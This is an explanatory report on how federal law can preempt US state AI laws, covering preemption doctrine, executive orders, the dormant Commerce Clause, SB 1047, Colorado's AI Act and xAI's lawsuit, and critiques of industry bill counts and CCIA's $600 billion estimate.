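# Interstate Competition and Federal Preemption of State AI Laws in the United States

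## How states regulate AI and how federal law can override them

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states have written their own. In 2026 state legislatures introduced 1,539 AI bills and enacted 280, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). Since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override these state laws through preemption, in which valid federal law displaces state law.

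In the dispute over state AI laws, one argument for a federal minimum is that states competing for AI companies will weaken their rules until all of them have weaker rules than they would jointly choose, a process known as a race to the bottom. An argument for a single national rule is that the states will otherwise produce a patchwork, meaning laws on one subject that differ in scope, definitions, duties or deadlines, and that these differences burden companies and slow the technology. The Constitution permits both a federal minimum and a single national rule, but only some branches of government can impose them, and only in certain ways.

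### Why states may legislate

States can regulate AI without authorization from Congress because they hold the police power, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no such general power, so each federal statute must rest on a power listed in the Constitution, such as the power to regulate commerce among the states. A state AI law therefore stands unless a challenger shows that it violates a constitutional limit or that federal law preempts it.

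Some of these laws put duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires transparency from them and protects whistleblowers. Other laws govern automated decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. Colorado's AI Act, since revised, was the most sweeping of these. Still others cover chatbots, deepfakes and children. Minnesota bans "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to a person's picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The AI company xAI has challenged that ban under the First Amendment, which limits states regardless of what Congress does. In September 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law, largely because xAI had sued so late, and the company appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

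The number of AI laws is a poor measure of how much they require. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a tally of 107 laws in 41 states for 2024. Sixteen states had set up bodies to study AI, fifteen had funded research programs, and twenty-two had banned AI-generated child abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery.

### Preemption by act of Congress

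The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), courts deciding whether a federal statute displaces a state law mainly ask what Congress intended. Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace laws within the states' police power unless its purpose was "clear and manifest". The Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an explicit preemption clause, and lower courts have since disagreed on this point.

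Even when a preemption claim is strong, companies must keep obeying the state law until a court rules. *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists the ways to bring such a claim to court. A company can raise preemption as a defense when a state enforces its law, or sue the responsible state official beforehand if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. Another state can sue if it can show a concrete injury. The federal government can sue directly or join someone else's case.

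Express preemption requires Congress to write the override into a statute. Courts read the wording closely because small differences can change the result. A clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject is broad. One that displaces them only where a federal rule is "covering" the subject is narrower, since the federal rule must itself address most of that subject. A ban on state "requirements" normally includes duties that judges have developed through injury suits, but the Supreme Court held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not bar such suits. An override can therefore fail because the clause does not cover the state law in question or because a savings clause elsewhere in the statute protects that law.

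A federal preemption law can also fail because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court said that a preemption clause must be best read as giving rights to private actors or restricting them. The Airline Deregulation Act passes this test, although it is worded as a ban on certain state laws, because it gives airlines a federal right to operate subject only to federal constraints. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Court's position more strictly and argue that Congress may not bar states from a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. The Congressional Research Service's account follows the wording of *Murphy* more closely. It leaves more room for a moratorium (a ban on enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years) without an accompanying federal rule, provided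 that the statute works as a right belonging to AI companies.

Conflict preemption requires a federal law that the state law conflicts with, but the federal law doesn't need an explicit preemption clause. A court first asks whether a company can obey both laws. In the Supreme Court's example of laws that can't both be obeyed, federal law forbids selling avocados with more than 7% oil and state law forbids selling those with less than 8%. If a company can obey both, the court asks whether the state law is still an obstacle to what Congress set out to do.

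Two cases about cars show the limits of obstacle preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among airbags and other restraints so that the technology could spread gradually. The Supreme Court blocked a state lawsuit that would have made airbags compulsory. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), regulators had allowed a choice between two kinds of rear seatbelt because of minor cost and design concerns, so the Court let the state lawsuit proceed. Courts have warned against open-ended searches for tension between state law and federal aims, and Justice Thomas rejects obstacle preemption altogether. A more basic difficulty in applying the doctrine to AI is that Congress has enacted no general AI rules for state laws to obstruct.

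Field preemption is the broadest kind, since it displaces even state laws that agree with federal ones. It requires either a federal scheme so pervasive that Congress left no room for the states or a subject in which the federal interest is dominant. Nuclear safety is such a field, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste, because the state acted for economic reasons. The Court has also said that a detailed federal scheme does not by itself show that Congress meant to occupy a field. A federal AI statute limited to frontier models would therefore be unlikely to preempt state laws on deepfakes or hiring through field preemption.

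### Floor and ceiling

Congress also chooses how much of state law to displace. Suppose a state requires AI companies to report serious incidents within 3 days, and Congress then passes a law that requires reports within 15 days.

Under floor preemption, federal law overrides weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in place. If the federal reporting deadline is 15 days, a state's 3-day deadline survives, and a company in that state must report to the state by day 3 and to the federal government by day 15. The federal deadline replaces a neighboring state's 30-day deadline. Under the federal law on electronic money transfers, for example, a state rule is not inconsistent with the statute if it gives consumers greater protection.

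Under ceiling preemption, states cannot require more than federal law does. Federal law would override the state's 3-day duty and leave only the 15-day duty, even though a company could satisfy both by reporting on day 3. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a federal law barred state slaughterhouse rules "in addition to, or different than" federal ones. The Supreme Court struck down California's extra requirements even though slaughterhouses could comply with both sets. The Court has twice allowed parallel state requirements, so under such a clause the state could probably keep a 15-day duty identical to the federal one and attach its own remedies to it.

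If Congress sets the 15-day deadline and says nothing about state law, it is unclear whether the state's 3-day rule would be preempted. Companies can meet both deadlines, so the outcome would depend on why Congress chose 15 days. If it wanted to give companies time to investigate before they report, a court might treat the 3-day rule as an obstacle, as in *Geier*. If it simply needed some deadline, *Williamson* suggests that the state rule would stand.

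### Agencies and executive orders

Federal agencies can also preempt state law, as the Department of Transportation's rule did in *Geier*, but only with authority that Congress has given them. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that without such authority an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone to displace a state's legislation. Courts therefore ask whether the statute covers the subject and whether the agency's action has the force of law.

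In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC's theory is that a company may deceive consumers if it steers an AI system's outputs away from what consumers reasonably expect, even when it does so to comply with a state law. Under that theory, the state law would conflict with Section 5.

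The theory has several weak points. Steptoe notes that the FTC framed the statement as guidance, not as a rule. States have long enforced their own consumer laws alongside Section 5, often together with the FTC, and Ropes & Gray expects states to argue that such a large step requires clear authorization from Congress. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that it cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The Federal Communications Commission has firmer authority because Congress expressly lets it preempt state rules that prohibit telecommunications services, but an AI model is not obviously such a service.

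An executive order has even less power to override state law. It directs federal officials, and it can displace state law only where it rests on a statute or on the president's own constitutional powers. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 tells the Justice Department to sue states and tells agencies to look for grounds for preemption, but it cancels no state law. Ropes & Gray points out that the order is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorized. The order itself also acknowledges that no national AI standard exists. A company that stopped obeying a state law because of the order could still face the state's penalties.

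### The dormant Commerce Clause

Courts can strike down a state AI law even where Congress has not acted. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Companies, other states and the federal government can all invoke it, and opponents of state AI laws often do, because a California rule can change a model that people use in Ohio.

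The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened that complaint. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs confined in spaces too small to turn around in, or from the offspring of such pigs. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on producers elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farms alike, but argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce in other states. The Court rejected this rule. It found that the older cases the producers cited involved states protecting local businesses from outside competition, and it observed that virtually all state laws have effects beyond the state's borders.

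Challengers can still make a narrower argument under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows a court to strike down a law that does not openly discriminate if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. The justices in the pork case split over this test. Three thought that no court could weigh the producers' costs against Californians' moral and health interests. Four, including two of those three, found that the producers had not even alleged a substantial burden. The Court did not rule out such claims but urged "extreme caution".

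A state AI law is therefore not invalid merely because it affects other states. A challenger must show that it favors local firms or imposes a burden heavy enough to invalidate it under *Pike*. Ropes & Gray observe that most state AI laws do not favor in-state developers. A company may also be able to offer a different version of its model within one state. The burden is greater when a company cannot do so because the law governs how it trains the model. But the Court upheld California's pork law even though it regulated how farmers in other states raised their animals. Howe (2023) reports in *Court upholds California animal-welfare law* that Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented in part, warned that the law "could provide a blueprint for other States" to impose their preferences on the country. Congress can address that concern by legislating, which the majority noted it had not done for pork.

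### Conditions on federal money

The federal government can also pay states to give up their laws. Congress sets the terms of a grant, an agency applies them, and each state decides whether to accept. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court required such conditions to serve the general welfare, be stated clearly in advance, relate to the program's purpose and not push states into violating the Constitution. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money if the state refused to expand the program.

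Executive Order 14365 tells the Commerce Department to specify when a restrictive AI law makes a state ineligible for some of the money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal broadband fund for states. A state that sued could argue that Congress never attached an AI condition to the program, that rules for AI models have little to do with building broadband networks, or that the condition was added after the state had joined. Even if the condition is valid, a state can turn down the money and keep its law.

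### How Congress treated earlier technologies

When Congress has faced this choice with other technologies, it has usually settled on a federal policy and then displaced defined categories of state law. The closest precedent for using preemption to deregulate is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Congress had concluded that competition should set fares, so it cut federal controls and barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". It left the rest of state aviation law in place, including rules on lost luggage and airport zoning (Bullock, *AI Federalism*, 2025).

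Dividing authority over electricity between the states and the federal government took half a century. Cities regulated the early power companies, and states began to take over in 1907. After courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress passed the Federal Power Act of 1935, which gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Nuclear power began as a federal monopoly. Congress allowed private ownership under federal licenses in 1954, and in 1959 it confirmed that states could regulate plants for purposes other than protection against radiation.

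Broader overrides exist, but they came with heavy federal regulation. For example, states may not set requirements for medical devices that differ from federal ones, because the Food and Drug Administration regulates those devices in detail. Bullock found no precedent for the moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025, which would have displaced nearly all AI-specific state law without replacing it.

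Past practice does not prove that Congress should wait this time. Bullock, who favors narrow preemption, concedes that early state rules can lock in bad policy and that a polarized Congress may find it harder than earlier Congresses did to legislate piece by piece. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a case in which Congress acted quickly. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a statute that replaced state labeling rules with a much weaker federal standard.

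## Whether competition between states weakens AI rules

The race-to-the-bottom argument for a federal minimum holds only if states weaken their AI rules to attract companies. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* argues that some will "slash regulations to attract companies" because every state has reason to compete for AI investment. States do want AI's benefits. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the reports of AI study committees in 18 states and found that they emphasized benefits over risks. But a state that wants AI companies can still regulate them, and how much it loses by doing so depends largely on whether a company can escape the rules by moving.

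### A game between two states

Suppose two states compete for an AI industry whose jobs are worth 10 in total, and each chooses a strict rule or a lax one. If they choose the same rule, each state gets jobs worth 5; otherwise, the state with the lax rule gets all the jobs. A strict rule also gives a state safety benefits worth 3, but only if the state has some of the industry to regulate.

| | State B is strict | State B is lax |
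|---|---|---|
| **State A is strict** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **State A is lax** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Each state does better with the lax rule whatever the other does. If its neighbor is strict, a lax state gets a payoff of 10 instead of 8, and if its neighbor is lax, it gets 5 instead of 0. Both states therefore choose the lax rule and get 5, although both would get 8 if they stayed strict. Promising to stay strict doesn't solve this, since each state gains by breaking the promise, but a federal floor does because it removes the lax option.

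This result depends on how easily companies move. Suppose only some of a strict state's jobs leave for a lax neighbor, and the safety value of its rule shrinks by the same proportion. If fewer than 37.5% of the jobs would leave, the strict rule is the better choice whatever the neighbor does. If more than 60% would leave, the lax rule is always better. Between those figures, each state does best by matching the other, so two strict states can both stay strict.

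The result also assumes that the number of jobs is fixed, so lax rules only move jobs between states. If lax rules in both states let the industry grow from 10 to more than 16, each state would have more than 8, and both would be right to choose lax rules.

Now suppose that the strict rule applies to every company that sells AI in the state, wherever it is located. Moving no longer lets a company avoid the rule, so the jobs stay split 5 and 5. A strict state gets 8 and a lax one gets 5, so strict is the better choice. A company can still threaten to withdraw its product from the strict state. If residents would lose more than 3 by going without it, the state is better off giving in. But the company would also lose its customers there, so the threat is less believable in a large state than in a small one.

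A company might instead follow the strict rule everywhere because running two versions of its product costs more. The lax state would then get the safety benefit without passing a law. This spread of a large state's stricter rule is called the California effect.

### The older dispute over charters and pollution

In 1974, the law professor William Cary argued that competition between states had led to a race to the bottom in corporate law. According to *Federalism and Takeover Law* (2001), Cary argued that Delaware had come to favor managers over shareholders because it relied on revenue from corporate charters. A company can incorporate in Delaware at little cost and without moving its offices or factories, and Delaware law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders.

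Competition between states for corporate charters is a poor guide to competition over product rules, because an AI company that reincorporates in Delaware still has to follow California's rules on what it sells to Californians.

Pollution is a closer comparison, since a factory has to obey the rules of the state where it stands. Swire, a law professor, lists the race to the bottom among the standard justifications for federal environmental law, along with the widespread view around 1970 that states had failed badly to protect the environment. Revesz, a law professor at New York University, attacked the race-to-the-bottom argument in a 1992 article, "Rehabilitating Interstate Competition". He asked why competition is desirable among sellers of ordinary goods but undesirable among states, which in effect sell companies the right to locate within their borders. On this view, a state that accepts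 more pollution in return for jobs may be giving its residents what they prefer, and a federal minimum standard would prevent that trade. Several scholars, including Swire, disputed this.

Revesz's argument is harder to apply where harm crosses state lines. A state weighing jobs against safety has reason to count only the harm to its own residents, but a cyberattack carried out with a model trained in Nevada could hit a hospital in Ohio. Nevada might then choose too weak a rule even if no other state were competing for its companies. That risk is also a reason for federal law, but evidence of it does not show a race to the bottom.

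The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that economic integration can make rules stricter. California adopted strict emission standards for cars, and other states tightened theirs to match. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an essay introducing research that grew out of Vogel's book, reports that virtually every scholar who has examined the popular belief in a global race to the bottom challenges it.

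The California effect does not seem to extend to pollution policy in general. *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) used data on pollution control costs in each state from 1977 to 1994 to examine whether other states followed changes in California. It found "at best a minor role for California". However, costs are only a rough guide to how firmly a state enforces its rules, and weak imitation of California is not evidence that other states were undercutting it.

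The evidence for the effect is stronger in the car trade. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* found that developing countries that export more cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on where a rule applies. A car must meet the standards of the place where it is sold, while a factory must meet those of the place where it operates. An AI model used over the internet is more like the car if the state writes its rule to cover sales.

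### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, is a good test because its opponents warned that companies would leave. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". According to the full text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), this included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included testing.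 Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable.

Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

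Supporters and opponents disagreed about how burdensome these duties were. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called them "not onerous", partly because developers claimed to follow similar procedures already. In an August 21 letter to Wiener opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks involve national security, and that federal policy would serve innovation better than "a patchwork of state laws". It accepted that states could legislate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

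OpenAI also warned in the letter that SB 1047 would cause engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". It did not say that it would leave the state. OpenAI quoted a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who saw a real risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California".

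Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the warning about departures a "tired argument" and replied that the bill would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. The bill's text supports this reply, because it defines a developer by the training a company does and does not mention the company's location. Incorporating in another state would therefore not have avoided the bill. Withholding models from California was a more serious threat, since the state would find it much harder to regulate a company that did no business there, but doing so would have meant giving up customers in the most populous state.

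The legislature passed the bill despite these warnings, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave mainly technical reasons. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky or the data sensitive. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

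Newsom's reasons do not show competition between states. He mentioned neither a rival state nor a company's threat to leave. His complaint about small models, if anything, supports regulating more companies. He also rejected OpenAI's position on who should regulate, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

The governor does raise economic concerns in the message, noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warning against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". The California Chamber of Commerce used similar language when it welcomed the veto, saying the bill had put "California's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024). A governor who feared losing companies would also have had reasons not to say so, so the message cannot rule out that motive.

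Events after the veto are better evidence. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law for frontier developers, even though California had as much reason as before to keep its AI companies. New York and Illinois then passed their own frontier laws instead of advertising themselves to companies that wanted to avoid California's. Industry opposition may well have weakened the law California finally enacted, but if the simple race-to-the-bottom argument were right, the other states would have held back.

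### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado is the clearest case of a state retreating from a strict AI law. Its 2024 Act, SB 24-205, would have required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, housing or credit, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Companies using such systems would also have had to adopt risk-management policies, review the systems every year, tell consumers when AI was making the decision and offer them an appeal.

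MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that Colorado modeled the Act on a Connecticut bill and passed it one day after a veto threat had essentially killed that bill. Colorado's lawmakers were evidently willing to act alone.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 "with reservations" and asked industry and others to help adjust it so that it would not "hamper development and expansion of new technologies in Colorado", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). A week later, business associations told Polis in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024) that the Act would harm local companies, AI startups and the state's future economic growth. Lawmakers could not agree on how to revise the Act, so they postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

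Federal pressure came later, when Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 singled out Colorado's Act as an example of a problematic state law (Gibson Dunn, 2025) and threatened the funding of states with such laws. In March 2026 Polis published a proposal that replaced the Act's bias audits and detailed risk-reduction plans with transparency notices. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the governor's office claimed broad support for the proposal from industry and consumer advocates.

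On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, arguing that the Act violated its freedom of speech, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, which was the Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law. The department objected that the Act pushed companies to take race and other protected characteristics into account, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

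Enforcement stopped a few days later. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the Justice Department join the case on April 24, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the halt on April 27 because all the parties had asked for it. The docket contradicts two other accounts. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) describes a temporary restraining order, and *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* (Cole) says Domenico approved the halt within hours of the parties' request.

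*Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) did not find the Act unconstitutional. It bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The same protection applies to any replacement law that Colorado passed in the same legislative session. xAI does not have to file its request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its regulations. By mid-November 2026, xAI had not filed, and the court had not ruled on any of its claims.

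Lawmakers introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The original Act had passed 28 to 7 and 41 to 22, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both, told CBS News (2026) that the first law was "pretty aggressive" and said, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

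The new law dropped the bias audits and the diversity exemption that the Justice Department had attacked. From January 1, 2027, developers must give technical documentation, including known limitations, to the companies that use their systems. Those companies must tell people when they are dealing with such a system and, within 30 days of a decision against them, explain the system's role in it. People can correct wrong data about themselves and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before suing. The April order also covers the new law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's case could therefore delay its start.

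Concern for the state's technology sector, lobbying by business groups, and federal pressure all pushed Colorado toward a weaker law. The push began before the federal pressure did. Governor Polis's doubts and the lobbying date from May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, and lawmakers had already postponed the Act before the executive order. Polis's March 2026 proposal also came before either lawsuit.

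The Justice Department's involvement probably still affected the result. The provisions that lawmakers removed included one the department had objected to, and the bill appeared a week after the department entered the case. But lawmakers also faced the end of their session and the June 30 start date. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original Act, told Bloomberg Government that leaving a hard AI bill until the last weeks was "par for the course".

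It is harder to say how much of this was competition between states. A governor can want to weaken a law because he believes it will stifle local companies, even if none of them could move. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Polis and Weiser also said that a "state-by-state patchwork" made it difficult to build a strong technology sector. That argument for one national rule does not depend on companies leaving for a laxer state.

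A company selling hiring software to Colorado employers could not have escaped the Act by moving its office to another state, because the Act covered developers doing business in Colorado. An employer could have partly escaped it by hiring elsewhere. Colorado gave up protections partly out of concern for its economy, which fits the race-to-the-bottom argument. However, there is little sign that the state was responding to a particular rival or to companies that had actually left.

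### Whether federal pressure also narrowed laws in Utah and Texas

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, claims that the December 2025 executive order led several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to scale back their AI legislation. If so, federal pressure would explain much more of the weakening of state AI rules than Colorado's case suggests. But Dunne names no law or bill in Utah or Texas, and the dates do not fit the claim well.

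The order did not cause the limits of Texas's AI law, because the state passed the law in 2025, months before the order. The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits specified uses of AI and sets up a "sandbox", a program in which companies can test systems under relaxed rules. It took effect on January 1, 2026, three weeks after the order (The Next Web, 2026). The Texas legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, so it had none in 2026 in which to cut the law back.

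Utah's main AI laws are also older than the order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2024 act that requires people in regulated occupations to disclose their use of generative AI. The law firm ZwillGen listed SB 226, a later Utah law on AI disclosure, among the existing laws the order might target. The order could still have discouraged new bills in Utah, whose legislature meets every year, but that would differ from narrowing an existing law. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, has continued to argue that states should keep the power to regulate AI.

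## Whether differing state laws burden AI companies

Advocates of preemption make three complaints about differing state AI laws. Complying with many laws costs more than complying with one, especially for small firms. Some state laws may contradict each other, so no single product can satisfy them all. One large state, usually California, may end up setting rules for people who cannot vote there.

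Critics of state AI laws make two different predictions. One is that companies would follow California's strict rule everywhere, creating a single standard. The other is that costly and contradictory state laws would make companies adjust their products and paperwork state by state. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2024) made both predictions about SB 1047 in consecutive sentences, warning that California's rules "could hit the entire country" and that contradictory laws elsewhere would create "an inefficient patchwork".

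Both predictions can come true, but for different laws. A company can satisfy two different reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. But if one state required chatbot companies to keep conversations for a year and another required them to delete conversations after a month, no single practice would satisfy both states, so a company could not follow either state's rule nationwide.

### What advocates of preemption argue

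According to the cost argument, each new state law takes a larger share of a small firm's budget than a large one's, because reading a statute and writing policies to match it costs a firm with 20 employees nearly as much as one with 20,000. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, warns that a company "could theoretically face 51 different pieces of legislation regulating the same activity". Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which asks Congress for temporary preemption and "regulatory clarity and consistency".

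One reply is that states can exempt small companies. California, New York and Illinois apply the main duties in their frontier AI laws only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This reply is weaker for laws on chatbots or hiring software, because many smaller companies sell these products.

Other advocates object mainly to what the states require. Frazier, a witness before a House Judiciary subcommittee, warned that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, complained of states "importing European-style technocratic regulatory policies to America". If all fifty states passed identical laws of that kind, the patchwork would end, but Thierer's objection would remain. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the R Street Institute, where Thierer works, says the worst state ideas are "proving contagious".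 But states that copy one another end up with more similar laws.

Another objection to state AI laws is that they can affect people in other states, who can't vote for the legislators who pass them. This objection is harder to dismiss than the one about compliance costs, because it holds even if compliance costs nothing. Since the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's pork sales law in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), it has mainly been up to Congress, not the courts, to address the objection. Other states can also answer part of it by passing the same rule through their own legislatures.

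### What the bill counts include

People who make the patchwork argument often cite the number of state AI bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025 (*$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*, 2025). Dunne gives over 1,200 introduced and almost 150 enacted for the same year.

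Timing probably explains part of the gap. CCIA published its count in November 2025 but used a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on July 10. Its table therefore shows only three enacted laws for California. By mid-October the state had enacted more than a dozen, including SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

Most AI-related laws that states have enacted place no duties on AI companies. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, sorted 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. They included 43 budget laws, some of which paid for university courses or wildfire forecasting, and 82 laws on deepfakes. North Dakota and Utah passed laws stating that an AI system is not a legal person. Only 33 of the 276, in 12 states, had rules specifically for companies or others that develop or use AI. Hayden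 also cites a MultiState tally for 2025 alone, in which 26 of 136 enacted laws directly regulated AI companies. By these counts, about 12% to 19% of the laws are relevant to the argument that differing state laws burden AI companies, and many of those do not concern the developers of large models.

CCIA predicts that each state will pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws". But according to the MultiState tally, about four in five of the laws enacted in 2025 put no mandates on private AI companies, so those laws could not impose conflicting duties on them. Even a few laws could be a heavy burden, though, because a single broad statute, such as Colorado's original AI Act, can require more of a company than dozens of narrow ones. State legislatures also enacted about twice as many AI laws in 2026 as in 2025, and Hayden's breakdown does not cover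 2026.

### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. The total combines $39 billion in savings on government contracts with $561 billion in extra tax revenue. CFO Dive notes that the group lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

CCIA projects that the government will spend $1.3 trillion on professional services contracts over ten years. It cites its own research finding that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, and assumes, without offering evidence, that a single national rule would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3% saving, or $39 billion, if contractors pass all of it on. This calculation is correct only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If half of workers already used it and adoption rose by a fifth, only 10 more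 in every 100 would start, and the saving would be half as large.

CCIA bases its tax figure on a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $659 billion in that year. It assumes the gain phases in from 2026, which adds up to about $3.2 trillion in extra output. It multiplies that total by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects, to get $561 billion.

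The result depends on the assumption that AI would add nothing to GDP through 2035 without preemption. CCIA's table compares GDP "with federal preemption", which includes the whole gain from AI, with a baseline that includes none of it. But Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, not of preemption, and published its forecast in September 2025, when no federal law preempted state AI laws. CCIA makes a weaker claim in its text, where it says that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year window.

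CCIA's estimate that preemption would bring in $561 billion in taxes in effect assumes that state laws would otherwise prevent all of AI's economic gain. If they would prevent a tenth of the gain, preemption would bring in $56 billion, and if they would prevent a hundredth, less than $6 billion. CCIA does not estimate what share of the gain state laws would prevent, although the burden of those laws is the point in dispute.

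Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total savings at up to $269 billion. It assumed a larger productivity boost for contractors (25%) but counted a constant $120 billion of extra output each year instead of a gain that builds up. The estimate more than doubled because CCIA changed its assumptions about AI and growth. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also notes that the $600 billion figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

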